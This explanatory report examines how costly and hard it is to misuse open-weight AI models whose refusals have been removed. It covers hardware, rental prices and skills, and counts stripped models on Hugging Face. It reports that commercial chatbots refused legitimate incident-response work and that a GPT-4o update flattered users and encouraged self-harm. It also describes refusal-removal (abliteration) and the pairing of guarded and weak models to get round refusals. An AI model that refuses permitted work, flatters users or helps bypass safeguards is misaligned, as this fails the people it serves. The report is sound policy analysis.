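# Practical obstacles to misusing open-weight AI models whose safety training has been removed

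## What a stripped open model is, and why its availability is in question

Companies that offer AI chatbots train them to refuse some requests. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR that Michigan Public republished, opens with the example of asking a popular chatbot how to make explosives from household items. The chatbot will most likely answer that this is illegal or breaks the provider's rules. Many people who write about AI misuse assume, often without measurements, that the person can then simply download a free model that complies, so the refusal achieves nothing. Whether this is true depends on the money and skill required and on the quality of the free model.

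In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models for others to download. The security team wanted AI help reading the attacker's log of more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models, whose guardrails blocked the material because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reported that this switch drew more attention than the break-in. But Hugging Face already owned the machines and employed people who knew how to use them. One reader commented under the disclosure that the company had "a few GPUs to spend" (the chips that run most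 AI models) and asked whether a smaller victim could manage with a smaller model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on quite modest equipment.

### Weights, refusals and what a release gives away

The model behind a chatbot is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. These are usually all called weights, though strictly the weights are the parameters that set how strongly one node of the network acts on another. Training adjusts the numbers repeatedly against examples until the model predicts or answers well. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference, and it needs a machine with enough memory to hold the weights.

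The model first learns patterns from an enormous body of text, and the developer then trains it further on a smaller set of examples that show, among other things, what to decline. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model can do, so anyone who can edit those numbers can change it. Editing a model to stop it refusing is called refusal removal, and abliteration is one family of methods for doing this. The result is a stripped model, which many sources call "uncensored". Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, according to the NPR report on Michigan Public's site.

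A closed model is one that people can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Much of its protection lies outside the model, in filters that screen prompts and answers and in staff who close abusive accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. (The term is narrower than "open source", since developers of most such models don't release the training data and code.) Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable external filters. Only the trained-in refusals then remain to be removed. Users sometimes get past a closed model's refusals with clever phrasing, so using a stripped open model is only one way to avoid safeguards.

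The same researchers use two OpenAI releases to show why releasing a model's weights is irreversible. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies of an open model. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider that a significant barrier to casual misusers, but motivated people can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

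Developers also cannot monitor open models directly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that after a download there is no central point from which a developer could observe use. Developers can embed watermarks or fingerprints in a model, or watch for abuse on comparable closed services and infer what people may be doing with the open ones, but these methods give only partial information. Nobody can therefore count how often people misuse stripped models, so much of the argument about them rests on indirect evidence.

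All of this applies to self-hosting, which means running a model on a machine one owns or rents. A person without such a machine can use an open-weight model through someone else's service, but then a provider can again keep records and cut off access.

### Where the assumption does its work

How much misuse a refusal prevents depends on how much worse the person's next best source is, in practice, than the help the guarded model would have given them. If that source is free, easy to use and just as good, the refusal only redirects the misuse.

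People on opposite sides of AI policy assume the fallback is available. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, and let only a small number of organisations use it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* objected that this restricted one model while the capability spread elsewhere, and cited two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, that had obtained comparable results with older open-weight models. The cybersecurity writer Tom Uren drew a similar conclusion in the headline *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). Others infer from the same premise that governments should ban open weights. The Vidoc and Aisle results are evidence that the capability had spread among people who find software flaws for a living, but they don't show what a novice could do with the same models.

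The assumption also enters decisions about releasing new models through the idea of marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it for malicious tasks and tested it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recounts that the company went ahead after concluding that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on one test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

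Comparing scores this way assumes that anyone who might misuse the existing models can already run them. If those models are awkward or expensive to run, the baseline is too high, and a new model that scores no better but runs on a cheaper machine could add a good deal of risk that the comparison doesn't show. Bengio and colleagues also worry that each release in a series can add a seemingly acceptable amount of risk while the total increase is large.

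*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives a further reason to think even a poor fallback could be dangerous. It points out that many harmful tasks combine difficult but innocent work with easy but harmful work. A strong guarded model will do the innocent part because it is harmless on its own, and a weak compliant model can do the rest. In one experiment, the goal was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw, over 300 test cases. The guarded model Claude 3 Opus and the weaker open-weight model Llama 2 70B each succeeded in about 3% of cases or fewer when used alone, but in 43% when used together.

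If that result carries over to other tasks, the compliant model doesn't have to be good, so it can be small and cheap to run. The gains were uneven, however. Another weak model went from roughly 24% alone to 50% in combination, one went only from 25% to 31%, and Llama 2 13B never got past 4%, so the weak model apparently needs some minimum competence. The test questions were synthetic, an AI model graded the answers, and all the models are now far out of date. Their age probably strengthens the finding, since success tended to rise as either model in the pair improved. Still, the pairing sends part of the work through a closed service, where the provider can see it, so someone who wanted a stripped model to escape notice loses some of that advantage.

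### Three meanings of "available"

People who call a stripped model available may mean that anyone can download the file, that a particular person can run it, or that it does the task well enough to matter. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The claim about downloading is almost entirely true, as explained above, but whether a person can run the model depends on the person and the model. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open-weight models at the start of 2025, needed at least $200,000 worth of GPUs even in compressed form, while a much smaller model derived from DeepSeek's could run on a personal computer. Both were free to download. A model that a person can run may still not do the task well enough, because the version that fits on a personal computer is seldom the one whose test scores caused the alarm.

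*Beyond Release* is the most systematic attempt to distinguish components that someone has made available from those that a given group of people can use in practice, which the paper calls accessible. Solaiman and colleagues divide accessibility along three axes. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to store, run and adapt a model. Technical usability covers the skill a user needs and whatever reduces that need, such as a chat interface or a ready-made software library. Utility covers what a working model offers its user, such as the languages it handles and the length of text it can take in.

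The paper considers researchers and small companies at least as much as criminals, and it lists benefits and risks for nearly every item. Some of the benefits are obstacles to attackers. High costs can put off malicious users, and a layperson cannot mount a sophisticated attack without first learning more. These obstacles also change, because once somebody has built an easy interface, everyone can use it, including people with bad intentions and little technical ability.

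Friction here means any expense, delay, skill requirement, loss of quality or risk of exposure that stands between a person and useful output from a stripped model. Two of the main frictions come from the framework: hardware and hosting correspond to resourcing, and skill to technical usability. The utility axis is not enough to cover quality, because Solaiman and colleagues explicitly exclude task performance, and a stripped model's performance often matters most for misuse. Tools fit the framework least well. It includes software that helps people run or adapt a model, but has no category for the harness, the software that lets a model act by giving it tools, memory and a loop in which it can take one step, read the result and take the next. A model that works through a task in this way is an agent, and a system of agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

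### What a download supplies

Some argue that publishing a model's weights amounts to giving everyone unrestricted access to it. Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR in a report republished by Michigan Public that "everybody can download and operate their own state-of-the-art model", and that a laptop costing about $400 can now run the software that removes refusals. The essayist Scott Alexander makes the same point about retraining a model for hacking in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. This view is strong because once one competent person has stripped a model and posted it, everyone else only has to find the copy. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Uren expects this to happen with each new release, and cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind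 the frontier.

In a July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees that open weights are very hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw, although he opposes banning them. He also writes that harmless open-weight models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". That is a large exception, because a $400 laptop cannot hold a state-of-the-art open-weight model. Schwartz's two remarks are therefore true of different models.

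Critics were warning that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would soon put its hacking ability in everyone's hands. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued against this in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in the week of the Mythos announcement. Someone would first have to train such a model and release the weights, he wrote, and users would then need a harness with tools the model knows how to use, as well as the computing power and software to run it. A download supplies only the weights. Lambert put the largest open-weight models of the time at about a trillion parameters and guessed that one on the scale of Mythos might have eight trillion. Serving it would take something like a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, at around $10,000 a day, and it might still be slow. Far fewer people can get that much computing power than can download a file.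 On this account, the model would give a more powerful tool to the best attackers but not to the average teenager.

Lambert asks readers not to take these figures as ground truth, and they support a narrower conclusion than the post's title suggests. Ten thousand dollars a day is too much for a hobbyist, but a successful ransomware gang could afford it and a state could do so easily. Lambert concedes that the actors who could pay are "still many". The point about tooling is weaker, since Lambert only presumes that Mythos has a special harness and says that outsiders knew nothing about how it works internally. The estimate is also for a model of one particular size, and the cost would fall if a smaller model could do the same work.

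The two sides agree about the download and differ mainly over whom they are worried about. The cost of hosting a model matters more to someone who fears a flood of amateurs, many of whom may be unable to pay it, than to someone who fears a few capable and determined groups. The task matters as well. Lambert grants that open-weight image generators crossed a red line long ago by letting people make sexual deepfakes of others without their consent. An image generator can be small, and its output does harm without any harness, so neither of the barriers in Lambert's argument applies.

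## The hardware needed, and what it costs to buy or rent

Open-weight models differ in size by a factor of several hundred, so the right hardware can be Noam Schwartz's $400 laptop or Nathan Lambert's hundred GPUs, depending on the model. Whether a machine can run a given model depends mainly on the machine's memory, and anyone can estimate how much memory a model needs from its published parameter count.

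### How much memory a model takes up

There are eight bits in a byte, so the rule for the weights is:

bytes for weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Models have long usually been published at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits, often 8 or 4, at some loss of quality, though *GLM 5.3 W4A8*, a compressed version of GLM-5.3, loses almost none. The sizes below are for 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center GPU with 80 GB of memory, and companies usually install such chips in servers of eight.

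| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | A machine that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small chat model | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop, or a phone with plenty of memory |
| A mid-sized model | 30 billion | 15 GB | A gaming GPU with 24 or 32 GB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | Three H100s (240 GB) |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 372 GB | One server of eight H100s (640 GB) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | Three such servers (1.92 TB) |

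Kimi K3 is the largest of these, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives its parameter count. GLM-5.3 is the successor to the model that Hugging Face's security team used in July. Z.ai's repository page for the series, *GLM-5* (2026), lists that earlier model at 744 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 has the same count, since PhalaCloud's *GLM 5.3 W4AFP8* reports a tensor-by-tensor check showing that its architecture is the same as GLM-5.2's. Other published figures range from 743 to 753 billion, which Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, attributes to which page one reads. The discrepancy doesn't matter in practice, because 10 billion parameters at 4 bits take up 5 GB.

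The rule gives a minimum, and real files are often larger because people who compress a model tend to leave its most sensitive parts at higher precision. The 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 takes about 465 GB, compared with the 372 GB the rule gives, according to *GLM-5.3*, a guide from vLLM, an open-source project whose software runs models on servers. Kimi K3's 4-bit weights take up 1.56 TB, according to Yotta Labs (2026), another seller of computing power, which is slightly more than eight 192 GB GPUs can hold.

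A model also needs working memory for the text it is handling. For every token (a word or part of a word) it has read or written, it stores two lists of numbers in each of its layers, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, stores 2,048 of these numbers per token in each of its 32 layers. The total is 65,536 numbers per token, or about 131 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A text of 8,000 tokens therefore adds about 1 GB, which a laptop can usually spare. The model's full window of 128,000 tokens adds 17 GB, more than four times the size of the 4-bit weights.

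An agent that works through long files and logs can need much more memory than a short question and answer, which needs little beyond what the weights take up. GLM-5.3 can take in about a million tokens. The 8-bit version, Z.ai's default, fits on one server with eight H200s (141 GB each), but vLLM recommends eight B200s (180 GB each) for using the full context window.

### Why a model can be light on computation and heavy on memory

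GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are mixture-of-experts models. Most of each layer consists of separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. GLM-5.3 uses eight of the 256 experts in a layer, so each token requires only about 40 billion of the model's 744 billion parameters. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token.

Each token then takes roughly as much arithmetic as it would in a 40-billion-parameter model. But the next token may go to eight different experts, and nobody can tell in advance which, so all 256 have to stay available. SGLang's *GLM-5.3*, a guide from another such open-source project, warns that memory requirements depend on total parameters, not active ones. A figure such as "40 billion active" can therefore mislead people about what a home machine can run.

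The active parameters do matter for speed. To produce a token, a machine has to move every weight it will use from memory to the processor, and for a single user this movement usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The upper limit is:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The RTX 4090, a gaming GPU from 2022, can move about 1,000 GB a second. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. With 27 billion parameters at 4 bits each, it reads 13.5 GB per token, so it cannot exceed about 74 tokens a second on this GPU. Intelligibberish (2026), a small website that ranks models for home use, lists 30 to 40. For a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, it lists 100 to 120, although the same calculation gives a limit of nearly 700. Two other mixture-of-experts models on the site reach only about 45. These figures come from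 one site, and it is not clear how carefully anyone measured them, but they fit the general pattern that the limit is a good guide for dense models and very optimistic for mixture-of-experts models, where other delays take up more of the time.

Large servers fall short of the limit for a different reason. The eight GPUs in a B200 server have a combined bandwidth of 64 TB a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. GLM-5.3 reads at least 20 GB per token at 4 bits, so in theory the server could produce 3,200 tokens a second for one person. In practice the chips must keep exchanging results. When the research group Epoch AI modelled the economics of inference, delays in the network between chips turned out to be a critical bottleneck, and the speed of a dense model rose only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth would then make it about a quarter faster.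 (One trick, speculative decoding, has a cheap process guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them together, which can double the speed.)

The formula also applies when someone keeps a large model in ordinary computer memory because GPUs are too expensive. A desktop computer's main memory moves about 100 GB a second, so GLM-5.3 could produce at most five tokens a second, on a machine with over 400 GB of memory. That is bearable for a conversation but slow for longer tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model wrote about 75,000 tokens per task on Z.ai's own coding test at its highest reasoning setting. That takes 14 minutes at the 90 tokens a second of Z.ai's service, and more than four hours at five tokens a second. The commenter who thought GLM-5.2 would run on modest equipment may have been right, but it would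 run slowly.

### What renting costs

H100s have usually sold for $25,000 or more each, so the 24 needed for Kimi K3 would cost at least $600,000, not counting servers, networking and electricity. Most people who want such a model for a week or a month would rent the GPUs instead.

Discussions of misuse often use a rate of $2 per GPU-hour. Anthropic's estimate that 2,200 GPU-hours of work on GLM-5.3 cost about $4,400 implies this rate. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) repeats that estimate. At $2 per GPU-hour, 24 GPUs cost $48 an hour, or $1,152 a day.

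By late 2026 this price was near the bottom of the market. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions with smaller cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. The largest cloud companies charge more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists a server of eight H100s at Amazon for $47.76 an hour, or $5.97 per GPU. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) puts the whole range at about $2 to $12, with interruptible machines sometimes below $2.

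| Basis for the rate | Per GPU-hour | 24 GPUs, per hour | 24 GPUs, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common assumption | $2.00 | $48 | $1,152 |
| Transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $66 | $1,578 |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 | $3.53 | $85 | $2,033 |
| Amazon, October 2026 | $5.97 | $143 | $3,439 |

A customer paying ordinary prices spends between 37% and 77% more than the usual estimate, and one who uses Amazon spends about three times as much. Renting newer chips costs a similar amount. Eight B300s have about 2.1 TB of memory, which in theory is enough for Kimi K3. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a late-November price of $10.85 an hour for each B300, so eight would cost $87 an hour, or about $2,080 a day.

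Twenty-four H100s are also close to the minimum that could work. Loading the actual 1.56 TB file leaves about 360 GB for working memory, and Yotta Labs recommends roughly 2 TB or more of memory in total. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips, and renting 64 would cost $4,200 a day at the October transaction price. That recommendation is presumably for companies serving many customers at once, and a single user could manage with fewer.

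Lambert's figures for a model on the scale of Mythos look reasonable by the same arithmetic. Eight trillion parameters at 8 bits take up 8 TB, the combined memory of a hundred H100s, and renting those for $10,000 a day works out to $4.17 per GPU-hour. With 4-bit weights, fifty or sixty chips would be enough, and at the October transaction price they would cost less than $4,000 a day.

Most misuse wouldn't require the largest model, however. GLM-5.3 scores about as well as Kimi K3 on a widely used index of general ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed it as the strongest open-weight model for cyber work in October 2026. A 4-bit version fits on eight H100s, which rent for $2.74 an hour each, or about $22 an hour and $526 a day in total. GLM-5.3-Flash would need three, at about $8 an hour. Because companies rent by the hour, someone could use GLM-5.3 for an evening for less than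 the price of a cheap laptop.

### One user on a machine built for many

At those hourly rates, one person renting hardware pays far more per token than they would to use the same model through a shared service. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3. Suppose one person rents eight H100s at $22 an hour and the model writes continuously at 90 tokens a second, the speed of Z.ai's service. It produces 324,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $68, about fifteen times Z.ai's price. If the model writes for only a tenth of the time, which is still a lot for somebody who has to read the answers, a million tokens cost nearly $680.

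The difference comes from batching. Once a machine has moved a block of weights out of memory, it can use that block for many people's tokens in little extra time. A shared service splits the expense of each pass among its current users, while a lone user pays for the whole pass. Reiner Pope, a chip designer, estimates that running without batching can cost up to a thousand times as much, according to Podcast Digest's *How GPT-5, Claude, and Gemini are actually trained and served*. That is the extreme case. The fifteenfold gap above is smaller partly because a service's price also covers its profit and idle hours.

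To match $4.40 per million tokens, a server that costs $22 an hour has to produce five million tokens an hour, or about 1,400 a second. That takes roughly fifteen conversations running constantly at full speed. A single conversation with GLM-5.3 could not reach that rate, because the bandwidth of eight H100s limits it to about 1,340 tokens a second even in theory (without speculative decoding).

Self-hosting breaks even at quite a low share of the machine's capacity. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by the data company Ornn, calculates that self-hosting on rented GPUs costs between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens at full utilization. Cost per token is inversely proportional to utilization, so dividing those figures by the service's price of $4.40 gives a break-even utilization of about 3% to 8%. Ornn's range covers several models, and GLM-5.3 is probably more expensive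 to run than most of them, so its break-even point is likely to be higher. The comparison also leaves out input text, for which Z.ai charges $1.40 per million tokens. If an agent reads ten new tokens for each one it writes, the service would cost $18.40 per million tokens written. The lone user's cost would then be about four times the service's price, or slightly more, since reading also takes machine time.

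A person with a few questions therefore pays a large premium to self-host a big model, in exchange for keeping the questions hidden from model providers. A group that runs twenty agents day and night pays little or no premium, and it needs no outside customers because its own agents keep the machine busy. Renting a server therefore suits industrial-scale fraud or hacking much better than it suits an individual's curiosity. Someone who already owns a gaming computer pays only for electricity to run a small model, so infrequent use carries no premium.

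### What else stands between a person and a rented machine

Renting GPUs normally requires opening an account, giving payment details traceable to a person or company, and accepting terms of service that forbid illegal use. How much these requirements deter people depends on how strictly the rental companies enforce them, and there is little public evidence about that. Nobody appears to have published a test of renting machines without a verifiable identity, or figures on how many customers the companies turn away.

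Rental companies' advertising suggests that small orders face little scrutiny. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises a machine in about 90 seconds, with a one-hour minimum and no contract. An employee could not review a new customer in that time, but an automatic check of a card or identity document might fit, and the 90 seconds may only start once the customer has an account. The same company quotes one to three days to set up a whole physical server. Larger orders also tend to involve talking to sales staff, who may ask what the hardware is for, so three linked servers for Kimi K3 probably attract more attention than one GPU for a small model.

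Terms of service are harder to enforce on rented hardware than on a chatbot. A company that rents out only the machine usually has no reason to look at what the customer's software is writing, and it may hear of a crime only when a victim or the police get in touch. The payment record can then help identify the renter, unless they used somebody else's details. For someone who fears prosecution, this record may be a bigger deterrent than the price, but it doesn't prevent anyone from renting.

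Supply has sometimes been an obstacle. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes the market in early 2026, when hourly rentals of every type of GPU were sold out and customers who had them kept them even after prices rose. A criminal with money would have had to wait like any other customer. By October there were rental transactions to index and dozens of advertised rates, so the shortage had evidently eased for single H100s. But an advertised rate doesn't prove that a customer could get 24 linked GPUs on the same day.

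### Capable models get smaller while memory gets dearer

The models that a given machine can run have been improving quickly. Epoch AI found that models that fit on the best gaming GPU of the day matched what frontier models, meaning the best of any kind, had achieved 6 to 12 months earlier. That GPU, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory. According to a copy of Epoch's page on Longterm Wiki, Epoch counted models of up to 40 billion parameters as fitting on it, which agrees with the memory rule (a model that size takes 20 GB at 4 bits, leaving 12 GB to spare).

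In Epoch's data, OpenAI's o1, a leading model in December 2024, correctly answered 75% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. In July 2025 EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, answered 74% correctly. In the same month a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba scored 53 on a composite index of ability, one point above o1, while xAI's Grok 4, then at the frontier, scored 68. A home user in mid-2025 could therefore run a model about as capable as the best of the previous winter, but considerably less capable than the best then available.

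Epoch's estimate for consumer hardware dates from August 2025, and its list of work on open-weight models showed no newer one by late November 2026. Epoch has updated its figures for the open-weight lag, which is the time between a closed model's release and that of an equally capable open-weight model of any size. This lag was around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cyber abilities, it was six to seven months in October 2026. A model that fits on a gaming GPU can hardly be ahead of the best open-weight model, so its lag in cyber abilities must be at least six or seven months and is probably longer.

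For 2026, there are two rough indications of how far small models lag behind closed ones. Intelligibberish reports that by May 2026 a 27-billion-parameter Alibaba model had scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Anthropic had reported the same score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so the lag on that test was eight months at most. But Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, and that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Ahmad Osman, an enthusiast for home AI who builds systems for running it, predicted in a 2026 conference talk that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. In *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), he calls this class of ability "frontier capability". GLM-5.2 was itself some months behind the closed models, so his forecast implies a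 lag of nearly two years.

Meanwhile, phones are getting more expensive. AI data centers need the same kinds of memory chips as phones and computers, and the market research company IDC estimates that these data centers now take about half of the world's capacity (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). In August 2026 IDC expected the average phone to cost $581, 27.6% more than in 2025 (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). In December it forecast that the average price would rise another 16.5% in 2027, to $682, and that shipments would fall by 14% in 2026 and 12.6% in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). The average phone would then cost about one and a half times as much in 2027 as in 2025, partly because cheap phones are leaving the market, which raises the average even if no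 single phone changes in price.

IDC expects PC shipments to fall as well, by 13.9% in 2026, to 255 million, and by 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, the lowest since 2005. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that IDC expects no relief until late 2028 and that the cheapest machines are the worst affected.

Renting has become more expensive too. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. The chip first shipped in 2022, so one would normally expect it to get cheaper. Ornn argues that demand for open-weight models helps keep older GPUs worth renting. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected demand for computing power to keep pushing up the price of frontier models, and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

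Small models are improving much faster than hardware prices are rising. A price rise of 30% or even 50% over two years would put off some buyers. It would matter most to people with little money, who may find that a new budget phone or laptop no longer has 4 GB to spare for an 8-billion-parameter model. Over the same two years, if Epoch's estimate still holds, the best model that a given gaming GPU can run improves by as much as frontier models do. Each new small model also makes the GPUs people already own more useful. The shortage therefore slows the spread of home AI among people who don't yet own a suitable machine, but does little to limit what existing owners can do.

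Hardware is a bigger obstacle for people who want the best open-weight models, where progress doesn't reduce the requirements in the same way. The best models have been growing. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best at the start of 2025, and Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters. Anyone who insists on the best open model needs more memory each year, at a higher price per hour, while people content with last year's ability need less.

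### Whether size makes a model safer

Some people who release or defend very large open-weight models point out that hardly anyone can run them at home. People in counter-terrorism reply that size is a logistical obstacle and doesn't make a model safe. An individual who can't run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters could still use it if someone with the means ran it for others, perhaps from a country that doesn't interfere.

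The reply is right on the main point. A refusal, while it lasts, applies to everyone who asks, whereas a model's size only stops people who can't afford the hardware. At the October transaction price, 24 H100s cost about $47,000 a month, which is not a large sum for an organisation. Size also offers no protection if a smaller model can do the same harmful task. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has less than half the parameters of GLM-5.3, turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack in an Anthropic test, and the hardware to run it rents for the price of a sandwich per hour.

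A barrier remains even when someone else hosts the model, because customers avoid the cost of hardware but pay a fee and risk exposure. The host must pay for the machines every day, even when few customers come, and must make the service easy enough to find that it attracts them. The company that rents out the machines can cut the service off, and investigators can look for its records, neither of which is possible with a file on somebody's own computer. Customers also have to trust a stranger with their requests.

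Hardware requirements can also give defenders time. If a capability first appears in a model that needs a rack of servers, and takes another year or two to reach a gaming GPU, software companies have that time to find and fix the flaws that the first users of the model would exploit. The delay helps only if defenders use it, and it doesn't protect against anyone who can pay $500 a day from the start.

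## The skill needed to find and run a stripped model

Even with a suitable machine, a person needs different skills to strip a model, to run one that somebody else has stripped, and to use it well enough to get a correct result. People who have one of these skills often lack the others. A hobbyist who strips models for fun, for example, may know nothing about biology.

The three skills also limit misuse to very different degrees. Only one person has to make a given stripped model, but everyone who wants to use it privately has to run it, and every user has to judge its answers.

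### Making one

Removing a model's refusals used to require understanding its internal workings and writing some code. Noam Schwartz told NPR that this was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading AI company. A tool that automates the process came into use in November 2025.

The skill once needed to strip a model prevented little misuse, because everyone who wants a stripped model can use the same posted copy. The cost of modifying a very large model also prevents little misuse, because only one person has to pay it, once. Difficulty in stripping a new model can delay the first stripped copy, or prevent it if nobody competent is interested.

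10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts stripped models and related files on Hugging Face. The company searched the site for more than fifty keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that each hold the files of one model or data set), published between January 2024 and early March 2026. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, then rejected 30% of them as irrelevant. It classed the remaining 12,360 as 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 547 blends of several models and 178 malicious data sets.

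In the 22 months before the automated tool appeared, people published about 89 original stripped models a month. In the four and a half months afterwards, they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts that had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. About half of the tool's users made more than one model, compared with a quarter to a third of those who used retraining methods. One account used the tool on 72 families of models in 79 days, so somebody will probably strip a new open-weight model soon after its release.

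The tool may not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves roughly 150 a month from other methods, well above the earlier total of 89. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, since 21% of all originals carried no sign of how they were made. The keyword search may also exaggerate the growth, because many models made with the tool are tagged with its name, which would make them easier to find than older ones.

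10a Labs ran its classifier only once, did not have people check a sample of the results, and did not measure how many stripped models the search missed or how many ordinary ones it wrongly included. The exact counts are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern. They also leave out other hosting sites and private repositories, so the total number of stripped models is probably higher.

### Running one

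Many originals are too big or in the wrong format for a home computer. The people who repackage them do most of the work a beginner would find hard. They quantize the model and save it in formats that popular software can open, so the user only has to pick a version that fits in memory. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies per original, and 41% of all entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on an ordinary laptop.

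The number of copies per original varies widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each, while originals from other producers averaged fewer than two. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest alone published 36%. That account takes requests from the public and has semi-automated its work. Stripped models make up only 6% of the models the third-largest account has repackaged.

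10a Labs then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for programs that use or recommend a stripped model, and found 1,643. People published about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new stripped models and at the same time as improvements to a registry that lets users install a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the programs mention that registry, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models powers 30% of the programs, mainly because the registry offers it by default.

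10a Labs concludes that the number of applications follows ease of installation more closely than the number of models available. The timing supports this, but only as a correlation. AI coding assistants also improved a great deal in 2025, which would have helped people publish more programs of every kind. Comparing this growth with that of ordinary AI applications over the same months would help separate the two explanations. The data also end about four months after the automated tool appeared, which gave developers little time to build on the extra models.

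If the conclusion is right, the number of stripped models is a poor measure of how easily people can misuse them. Hugging Face listed about ten times as many abliterated models in May 2026 as in 2024, according to the NPR report, but one adequate model with a simple installer helps a beginner more than thousands to choose from. The large selection may even confuse beginners, because the models differ in quality and many still refuse some requests. In Sokhansanj's 2025 survey, which 10a Labs cites, stripped models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

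The company classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that safeguards would block. It classed the rest as ambiguous. These include chatbots and document-processing tools, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes. A malicious purpose doesn't show that a program works or that anyone has used it. Together, the 1,643 applications had collected about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or seven each on average. The 109 built on one producer's models accounted for more than a third of the stars, so most of the others had attracted very little interest.

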